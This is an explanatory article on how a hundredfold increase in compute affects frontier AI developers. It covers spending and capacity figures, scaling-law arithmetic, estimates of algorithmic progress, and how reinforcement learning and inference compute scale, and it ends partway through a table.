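# What a Hundredfold Increase in Compute Does to Frontier AI Developers and the Systems They Build

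## What can grow a hundredfold, and how long it takes

Compute is the computing power that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. The heaviest users include the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have been multiplying their compute three or four times a year, and at such rates a hundredfold increase takes three to five years. But a hundredfold increase can mean a hundred times the money, a hundred times the chips or a training run a hundred times larger, and these happen at different times.

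### Units and stages

The smallest unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A training run's size is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. For a whole company it is easier to count chips, but chips differ greatly in speed, so the research organization Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases this unit on the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor with an on-paper speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (a low-precision format that works well for neural networks). Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents.

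Data centers are also measured by the electric power they use. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A model goes through several stages, all of which use the same chips. In pretraining, it learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it according to a score. Inference is running the trained model, either for customers or for the company's own staff. Researchers also run experiments, most of which never lead directly to a released model. The run that does produce a released model is called the final training run. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to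 R&D*).

### Four quantities

Much writing about scaling focuses on the largest training run. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model, on 16,000 H100s, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that this was about twice the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the compute used in the largest runs has grown four to five times a year, though data on closed models are thin after early 2025. Extending that trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 puts a run a hundred times its size between early and mid-2026. Because the data are thin, it is unclear whether any developer has done one.

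A company's total capacity is all the chips it can use at a given moment, including rented ones (OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs). A training run uses some share of those chips for weeks or months. Training a model with a hundred times the compute of Llama 3 405B, over the same number of days and with the same efficiency, would take 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That is almost all the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, when about half of its compute went to inference. So a company's capacity can grow a hundredfold while the compute for its largest run grows much less. The compute for a run can also grow faster than capacity for a while, if the company gives the run a larger share of its chips or more time.

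Spending is a flow of money over a quarter or a year. Companies report it more often than they report chips, so it is the easiest of the four quantities to follow. It is also the hardest to convert into FLOP, because prices change.

Compute per task differs from the other quantities in this section because a developer can raise it a hundredfold in an afternoon. A model that reasons at ten times the length and makes ten separate attempts uses roughly a hundred times the compute on the same question. This requires no new chips, although no company has enough to do it for every customer at once. Direct measurements of compute per task are scarce. The closest available evidence is an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which finds that coding-agent usage by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. At that pace,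 a hundredfold increase takes under seven months. But total usage also rises when researchers hand over more tasks or switch to more expensive models, so it is a loose proxy for compute per task. Usage also cannot keep doubling monthly for long on a fleet that quadruples in a year.

All of these are amounts of physical compute: operations, chips, watts, or the money that pays for them. Effective compute adds the progress of algorithms. If researchers find a method that reaches the same result with half the operations, each physical FLOP is worth two of the old ones. In symbols,

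effective compute = C × A

where C is physical compute and A is the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. The growth rates multiply too. Suppose physical compute grows 4x a year and algorithms double its worth each year (the doubling is only an illustration). Effective compute then grows 8x a year and reaches a hundredfold in 2.2 years, by which time physical compute has grown about 22-fold. The trouble is that A depends on which result one holds fixed and which date one starts from, and it does not show up on any invoice. A claim about a hundredfold increase in effective compute therefore rests on a softer number than a claim about chips.

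### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity that grows by a factor g each year has grown by g^t after t years. Setting g^t equal to 100 and solving for t gives

years = ln(100) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln(100) is about 4.605. The table works this out for the rates that Epoch AI has estimated.

| Growth per year | Years to a hundredfold | Series with about this rate |
|---|---|---|
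| 5x | 2.9 | Largest training runs, upper estimate |
| 4x | 3.3 | Largest training runs, lower estimate; OpenAI's computing capacity; Anthropic's spending |
| 3x | 4.2 | OpenAI's electric power; OpenAI's spending; the world's stock of AI compute in 2025 |
| 2.5x | 5.0 | Computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter |

The spending rates come from a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The rate for chip sales, equivalent to a doubling every nine months, comes from Epoch AI's data for the period since 2024. The 2.5x growth in sales in the bottom row is consistent with the tripling of the world's stock in the row above it, because sales are additions to the stock. If sales kept growing at 2.5x a year, the stock's growth would eventually settle at that rate too.

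The decimals in these figures mean little. OpenAI's 4x annual growth rests on three year-end readings, or two growth steps, which Epoch AI says is too little evidence for a stable trendline. Growth of 3x a year instead of 4x would delay a hundredfold increase by almost a year.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have already done

Measured in dollars, Anthropic has come closest to a hundredfold increase. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In 2025 it spent about $7.33 billion, three times the 2024 figure, according to the Reuters reporting in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Leaked*. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. The third-quarter figure agrees with the company's amended prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine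 months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, which implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.8 billion.

Four such quarters would come to almost $40 billion, some ninety times the spending of 2023. This comparison makes the increase look largest, because it multiplies the latest and largest quarter by four and compares the result with a full year of much slower spending. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, spending for calendar year 2026 will be about $29 billion, or 66 times that of 2023. Either way, the company's spending has grown most of the way to a hundredfold in a little over three years.

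OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its capacity over time in units of power. Epoch AI converts these figures into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 640 |
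| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 920 |

OpenAI's electric power capacity grew 9.5 times in two years, and its computing capacity grew about 17 times. Computing capacity would need to grow another sixfold to complete a hundredfold increase. At 4x a year, that would happen in the spring of 2027.

These numbers are uncertain. OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and from rounding alone, power could have grown anywhere from about 7 to 13 times. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending instead of its power, gives 1.64 million for the same date, close to the first. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024 (506,000 against 384,000). If the higher figure is right, capacity would have grown a little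 over threefold in 2025 instead of more than fourfold.

### Why money, power and capacity give different multiples

The gap between 9.5 and 17 arises because newer chips do more work per watt, as the last column of the table shows. Based on figures in Epoch AI's documentation, an H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1,450 watts, while a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and is 2.53 times as fast. A megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100-equivalents using H100s, or about 1,210 using GB200s. As OpenAI filled its new data centers with newer chips, each megawatt it added provided more computing than the last. Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which probably made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power at the end of 2025, provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 1.4 gigawatts at Anthropic provided less computing than it would have at OpenAI.

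A gigawatt figure can mean either the power that reaches the computing equipment or the building's total power, including cooling. The total is 1.1 to 1.7 times the power that reaches the equipment. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figures refer to equipment power, with a 10 percent chance that they refer to total power.

Spending and capacity grow at different rates for two reasons, one of which is just timing. OpenAI's reported cloud bill rose by a factor of 2.4, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, while its capacity more than quadrupled. The bill covers the whole year, including the months before most of the new chips arrived, while the capacity figure was measured on December 31.

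The other reason is price. Rental prices for an H100-equivalent fell through 2024 and into 2025, then rose in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, wrote in July that spot prices had risen more than 40 percent since February, and that Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, or about $11 per chip-hour. Epoch AI cites survey prices from August 2025 of $3.30 to $3.96 per chip-hour for three-year rentals of the same chips. The SpaceX price is hearsay, and the contracts may differ in length and in what they include, but a roughly threefold gap is hard to explain by contract terms alone.

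Some of Anthropic's ninetyfold increase is therefore likely to reflect higher compute prices. The share can't be calculated from the prospectus because, as Tom's Hardware notes, Anthropic discloses neither its gigawatts nor its mix of chips. The best outside estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the company went from 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. Epoch bases the first figure on spending and the second on power. The intervals around them are wide enough that the increase could be anywhere from threefold to twelvefold.

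Even capacity in H100-equivalents is only theoretical. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can move data through memory and to other chips than on how fast it can do arithmetic. Epoch AI found that capacity grew 4.6 times in a year when measured by how well the hardware runs AI agents, compared with 2.6 times when measured by the usual count of operations.

### Gradual or sudden, everyone or one company

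The increases so far have been gradual, and other things changed over the same years. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express, and its researchers were improving their methods the whole time. We can therefore learn little about the effect of compute alone by comparing the company before and after its ninetyfold increase in spending. Imagining a sudden hundredfold increase is useful because keeping the staff and algorithms the same would isolate that effect.

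No company's total capacity has jumped by anything close to a hundredfold. The largest abrupt change on record at Anthropic is probably its 2026 agreement to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had built for itself. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, twice its entire compute bill for 2025. A hundredfold jump from OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would take 174 million H100-equivalents. The whole world had between 16 and 20 million at that time, depending on how many of the chips already sold were running.

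The Colossus deal also shows how one developer can gain compute without the industry as a whole gaining any. The chips stayed where they were and changed users, and SpaceXAI gave up nearly half of the capacity it had held at the end of 2025. This kind of growth is limited. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even if it took over all the other compute, its capacity would rise only seven- to tenfold. The rest of a hundredfold increase has to come from new chips, and competitors will get some of those unless OpenAI secures them all.

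If a developer quadruples its compute every year while the world's stock triples, as at recent rates, it reaches a hundredfold increase in 3.3 years. Over that time the world's stock grows about 38-fold and the developer's share of it grows 2.6-fold. Most of the increase would come from growth in the world's stock, so a developer that only kept its share would still end up with about 38 times the compute it started with.

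## How much capability a hundredfold larger training run buys

The best-understood use of more compute is a larger pretraining run. Formulas called scaling laws predict a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Predicting what a model can do from its error is much harder. It is also much harder to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better algorithms, because compute has grown while algorithms have improved.

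### The formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. No model can reach the zero loss of a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted the formula

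L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text. Together the two penalties make up the reducible part of the loss. The exponents set how fast they shrink: with α = 0.34, a model ten times larger has a size penalty 2.2 times smaller, since 10^0.34 is about 2.2.

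Compute comes in through a second formula, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training run's total FLOP. A hundredfold budget could pay for a hundred times the parameters, a hundred times the tokens, or anything in between. Minimizing L for a fixed C gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the best use of a hundredfold budget is ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with scale when the exponents are nearly equal. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter.

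### A worked example

The original paper printed the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla they give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, so a hundred times the compute, give

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The total loss falls by only 6 percent, but the reducible part halves, from about 0.25 to 0.12.

These constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of dots in one of the original paper's charts and fitted the formula again. It found that the original paper had rounded its constants, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. It also found that the fitting software had stopped before reaching the best answer, which one of the original paper's lead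 authors later confirmed. The new fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that no amount of compute removes (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla: loss (reducible part) | 1.94 (0.25) | 1.97 (0.16) |
| 100 times the compute | 1.81 (0.12) | 1.89 (0.07) |
| 10,000 times the compute | 1.75 (0.06) | 1.85 (0.03) |

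In both versions of the formula, a hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the reducible loss, or slightly more with the corrected constants, and the next hundredfold increase removes about half as much as the first. The two versions differ in their floors. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.814 after the first hundredfold increase, but the corrected floor is 1.817, so under the new fit no run of any size could reach 1.814. The standard error on the corrected floor is 0.03, far more than the gap between those two figures, so the data don't show which version is right.

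The example also extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind it. A run at the top of both of Hoffmann's ranges, 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, would use about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The larger run in the example uses about 1,200 times that. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used smaller runs to predict the loss of larger ones and found that the original method's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

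AI developers have already made this hundredfold increase. The larger run, at 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses about one and a half times as much compute as the run that produced Llama 3 405B.

### When there isn't enough text

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), which implies that Llama 3 405B was trained on about 16 trillion tokens. A run a hundred times larger, with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, would need about 4 trillion parameters and 160 trillion tokens. This calculation assumes that ten times as much useful text is available, which the formula cannot establish.

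If a developer has no more text to train on, it could keep Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and spend the whole hundredfold increase on a larger model. With the original constants, the loss would then fall to 1.87, compared with 1.81 for the balanced run, and the reducible part would shrink by about 27 percent instead of half. (With the corrected constants, it would shrink by 42 percent instead of 56.) Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85 under the original constants, because the full data penalty would remain. Under either set of constants, a developer short of text can't match the balanced run's loss by making the model bigger.

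The formula counts every token equally, although a model learns less from a second reading of a page than from the first, and more from some pages than from others. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bi and colleagues that higher-quality text lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Developers can also use existing models to write new training text. This shifts some of the compute from the final training run to the preparation for it, which an estimate based on 6ND doesn't include.

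Commercial developers often depart from the compute-optimal ratio because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run for customers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Llama 3 405B went somewhat higher, to about 40 tokens per parameter. The higher the ratio, the sooner a developer needs more text.

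### From loss to tasks

At a loss of 1.94, the model assigns the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 14.4 percent. At 1.81, the probability is 16.3 percent. This small difference compounds, so over a passage of 100 tokens the larger model assigns the real text about 200,000 times the probability that the smaller one does.

Neither description is enough to predict whether the larger model can find a bug in a program. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with any one skill. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000, a model could acquire it completely and the average would hardly change. The relationship between loss and ability is even less regular for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes a 50-step task without an error about 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes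 about 60 percent of the time. A small, steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and the formula can't be used to predict how close a given task is to such a jump. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also cautions that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks.

The alternative is to measure performance directly, with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by combining many of them: 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the model behind it, which comes from educational testing:

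expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, with no assumptions about compute or release dates. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The same gain in capability can raise scores much more on one benchmark than on another, depending on each benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and WeirdML, which has a shallow one. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

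### What 809 models show about compute

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined how much of the improvement in models' benchmark scores came from training compute. They used compute estimates for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with the models' scores, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute those models use to do this.

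Their regression is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

where y is the score as a fraction. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which straightens out the S-curve. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures what one company does better than others (the "secret sauce"), and the residual is whatever is peculiar to one model.

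Mertens and colleagues estimate b at 0.79. A hundredfold increase in compute then adds 1.58 to the log-odds, or multiplies the odds by 4.8, which would take a model from 30 percent to about 67 percent with everything else equal. The gain may be smaller at the frontier. For the larger models from major developers, b was only 0.47, and the same increase would take a model from 30 percent to 52 percent. For the smaller models from those developers, b was 1.10. Each group has just 61 models, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the groups is large.

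Dividing the other terms by b converts them into equivalent changes in compute. Shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5, meaning that matching the scores of late 2024 with the methods of early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times the compute. The developer effects run up to a factor of 61, with Microsoft about 60 times as efficient as small developers and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimates for the leading companies, about 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, are weak because the standard errors are nearly as large as the coefficients. Efficiency also varies within a company, where a model at the 90th percentile turns compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

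The study's main finding is that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores. The frontier figure comes from comparing the best models in the sample's first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Estimated training compute grew about 5,000-fold between them, and the score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent.

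| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer-specific efficiency | +0.3 |
| Model-specific residual | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The increase in estimated compute alone predicts a much larger gain than the newer model achieved, so the residual is negative.

### Why higher estimates of algorithmic progress change the split

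Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a different answer with an early version of the method behind the ECI. They first measured capability from benchmark scores and then related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Compute and algorithms improve together over time, so comparing old and new models can't separate their effects. The team therefore estimated k only within families of models that share the same methods and data and differ mainly in size. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta and each with four models, and got an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. Dividing 0.30 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the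 same capability.

This figure is very uncertain. The range across the three families runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The estimate based on Llama 3.1 alone is 20-fold, which the team is suspicious of but has found no reason to discard. The central estimate rose to 9-fold when the team tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

The 7.5-fold gain in Mertens and colleagues' study came over a little more than a year and a half, or about 3.5-fold a year. Over the same period, 6-fold a year would give a factor of about 18, and 9-fold a year about 36. Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Ho and colleagues included reasoning models but measured only training compute, so gains from spending more compute on each answer are counted as algorithmic improvements.

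The two teams disagree even more about how much of the progress came from algorithms and how much from compute. In Ho and colleagues' data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Algorithms account for about 0.30 of that, which leaves about 0.25 for compute. This is close to an even split, far from the other team's 80 to 90 percent.

Most of this disagreement seems to come from the 5,000-fold growth in compute, which is hard to accept as a measure of how fast the frontier moved. The starting point, Llama 2 70B, was already behind the frontier when it came out in July 2023. GPT-4, released four months earlier, used about 25 times as much compute and scores 13 points higher on the ECI. The end point is also doubtful, because Mertens and colleagues took the compute of large closed models from outside estimates, which they describe as subject to substantial uncertainty. Their figure for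 GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 200 times GPT-4's compute. If compute had grown four to five times a year, the trend in the largest runs, it would have reached only 15 to 23 times GPT-4's by then. An estimate ten times too high would also produce a large negative residual like the one in the table.

If frontier compute grew four- to fivefold a year, it grew about 10- to 14-fold over the period in which shared algorithmic progress contributed 7.5-fold. The study's own estimate of algorithmic progress then also gives a fairly even split between the two. When the study repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, compute was still the largest source of frontier progress. So compute was probably the biggest single contributor among models that don't reason at length, but the 80 to 90 percent figure depends too heavily on the choice of two models.

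These estimates also replace the doubling used earlier to illustrate effective compute. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, effective compute grows a hundredfold in about 1.7 years, while physical compute grows only about 11-fold. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, the hundredfold increase takes about 1.4 years, and physical compute grows only about 7-fold.

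### Algorithms that work better at large scale

Multiplying compute by a single factor to account for better algorithms is accurate only if they save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and some may not. Suppose a new method makes no difference at 10²¹ FLOP but gets more out of each further increase in compute, so that k is 10 percent higher. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a run using the new method would match a run using the old method with 2.5 times the compute. At 10²⁷ FLOP, it would match one with 4 times the compute.

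Suppose a developer goes from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP and also adopts the method. If it adopts the method first, the method contributes nothing and the whole improvement appears to come from compute. If it scales up first, compute is credited with a factor of 10,000 and the method with another 2.5. The final model is the same either way, so nothing about it can settle which accounting is right. A study that measures algorithmic progress mostly on small models will tend to attribute the whole improvement to compute, while one that measures it at the frontier will tend to credit the method with part of it.

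Ho and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't have enough data to test it, so they assumed it makes no difference when estimating their 6-fold figure. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change over time in the effect of compute on scores. This is some evidence against a large effect of this kind, though most of the 809 models are much smaller than frontier models.

If such methods matter, a comparison within one family of models understates how much a developer gains from a hundredfold increase when it also adapts its methods to the new scale. A company without the compute would also benefit little from learning how the larger company trains its models.

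### What the capabilities index adds

Multiplying Ho and colleagues' k, 0.168, by ln(100) gives a direct estimate of the capability gained from a hundredfold larger run. The gain is 0.77 units, or about 1.4 years of frontier progress at the rate they measured. With the lowest and highest k among the three families, the estimate ranges from 1 to 1.7 years.

The current ECI scores show a similar pattern. In Meta's Llama 2 family, the 70-billion-parameter model scores 113.6 and the 7-billion one 98.4, so ten times the compute on the same data raised the score by 15 points. In the Llama 3.1 family, which includes Llama 3 405B, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters took about 50 times the compute and added 13.6 points. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, a hundredfold increase would add about 30 points in the older family and 16 in the newer one. In the newer family, the step from 70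 to 405 billion parameters added only 3.5 of the 13.6 points. This fits the weaker effect of compute that Mertens and colleagues found among larger models, although individual scores are uncertain by several points and two families are a small sample.

The highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026. Among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it rose by 6 points a year. The highest score rose from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 26 points in 21 months.

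Larger training runs can explain only some of this. Compute in the largest runs, growing four- to fivefold a year, would have increased 11- to 16-fold over those 21 months. At the rates found in the two Llama families, that increase would account for 8 to 18 of the 26 points. The true contribution could fall outside this range, since the compute trend and the Llama comparison may not apply to the newest closed models. But for compute alone to have caused the acceleration, training runs would have had to start growing more than twice as fast in late 2024, and there is no sign that they did.

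Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points to three other changes that came within a few months of each other: developers did more reinforcement learning, they used more compute for inference, and their models began to write out their reasoning before answering. All three use compute, so a hundredfold increase can still support them, but a formula based on parameters and pretraining tokens doesn't account for any of them. Because the changes came so close together, the index can't show how much each contributed.

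The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it in three of the four measures it examined, all weighted toward programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply in those fields because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare with.

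## How reinforcement learning and inference compute change what is built

Until about 2023, developers put most of their additional compute into pretraining larger models on more text. In 2024 reinforcement learning became a second thing to scale, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Since then developers have also put compute into agents, which are models that use software tools and can work on a task for hours, and into groups of agents working in parallel. Unlike pretraining, which a developer pays for once per model, an agent's work costs the developer money every time someone sets a task.

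A larger pretrained model tends to be better at almost everything covered in its training text. The gains from scaling shrink as the scaling laws predict, and a larger model costs more to run because each token passes through more parameters. Getting the chips also takes time. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would need to increase its capacity tenfold each year, which Josh You of Epoch AI calls unrealistic in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. He thinks one every three years might be feasible, but that would still require almost fivefold growth a year.

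### One reinforcement-learning step

A reinforcement learning step starts with a task that a computer can check. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how to make such tasks from old software projects. A program searches for past changes that fixed a problem, and keeps a change only if at least one test fails without it and all the failing tests pass with it. One pipeline got 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 changes this way.

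The model then attempts the task several times. If it makes 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and four pass the tests, the average score is 0.25, because each passing attempt scores 1 and each failing one scores 0. A common method called GRPO, in its simplest form, subtracts this average from every score, which leaves +0.75 for the passing attempts and −0.25 for the failing ones. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in a passing attempt slightly more likely and every token in a failing attempt slightly less likely.

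Each update changes the model's behavior slightly, so the model has to write new attempts for the next step. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning therefore goes to inference. Developers run many tasks at once, and the infrastructure for Kimi, a Chinese developer's line of models, can handle more than 10,000.

If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This almost never happens on a task the model solves half the time. On a task it solves 1 percent of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85 percent of cases, and even 100 attempts would all fail in 37 percent. Harder tasks need more attempts, as Kourabi and Patel also point out, so each useful lesson takes more compute on the tasks where the model has the most to learn.

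Reinforcement learning provides less feedback per token as attempts get longer. In pretraining, the model is corrected on its prediction of every token, so a 10,000-token document provides 10,000 corrections. A 10,000-token attempt that ends in a pass or a fail provides at most one bit of information. An agent that works through a million tokens before being tested still gets at most one bit, and uses about a hundred times the compute. Because the score applies to the whole attempt, the update discourages the good steps in a failed attempt along with the bad ones.

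In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates that reinforcement learning receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. The estimate doesn't account for how useful the information is. One bit about whether a program works may be more useful than a great many bits about the next word on a web page, and Ord notes that reinforcement learning can find solutions that no human text contains.

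Developers can get more feedback from a long task by grading each step, but somebody has to write the grading rules and build the environments where the model practices. Kourabi and Patel put the price of one such environment, a working copy of a commercial website, at about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A developer with a hundred times the compute doesn't automatically have a hundred times as many good tasks to use it on.

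### Published curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), looked for a formula that could predict the result of a long run from its early part. Every 100 training steps they gave the model 1,000 problems that it had not trained on, let it make 16 attempts at each, and recorded the average pass rate. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than the power laws of pretraining:

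R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The gain from a hundredfold increase in compute depends mostly on where on the curve it starts. Suppose R₀ is 20 percent, A is 70 percent and B is 1. Increasing compute a hundredfold, from a tenth of C_mid to ten times C_mid, raises the pass rate from about 25 to 65 percent. Another hundredfold increase adds less than 5 points, because the model is already close to the 70 percent ceiling.

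A better reinforcement learning method can raise the best performance a model reaches or only get it there sooner, and the two are easy to confuse in a short experiment. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a much larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match a model with 8 billion parameters. So pretraining and reinforcement learning use the same limited supply of chips, but each makes the other more productive.

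According to the same survey, the study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about a day's work for a cluster of 16,000 chips. That is large for published research and small for a frontier developer. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that most runs end before reaching the plateau, so several teams use a simpler formula in which the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Both formulas fitted the paper's data almost perfectly. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. A hundredfold increase is far outside that range, and the two formulas disagree badly there because only one has a ceiling.

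### Ord's comparison with inference

The best-known evidence from a frontier developer is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out that each covers about a hundredfold range. He then compared these charts with a later one that shows scores for o3, the next major reasoning model, on another version of the test.

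| What increased | By how much | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100x | 20% to 80% |
| Reinforcement-learning compute, o1 | 100x | 33% to 66% |
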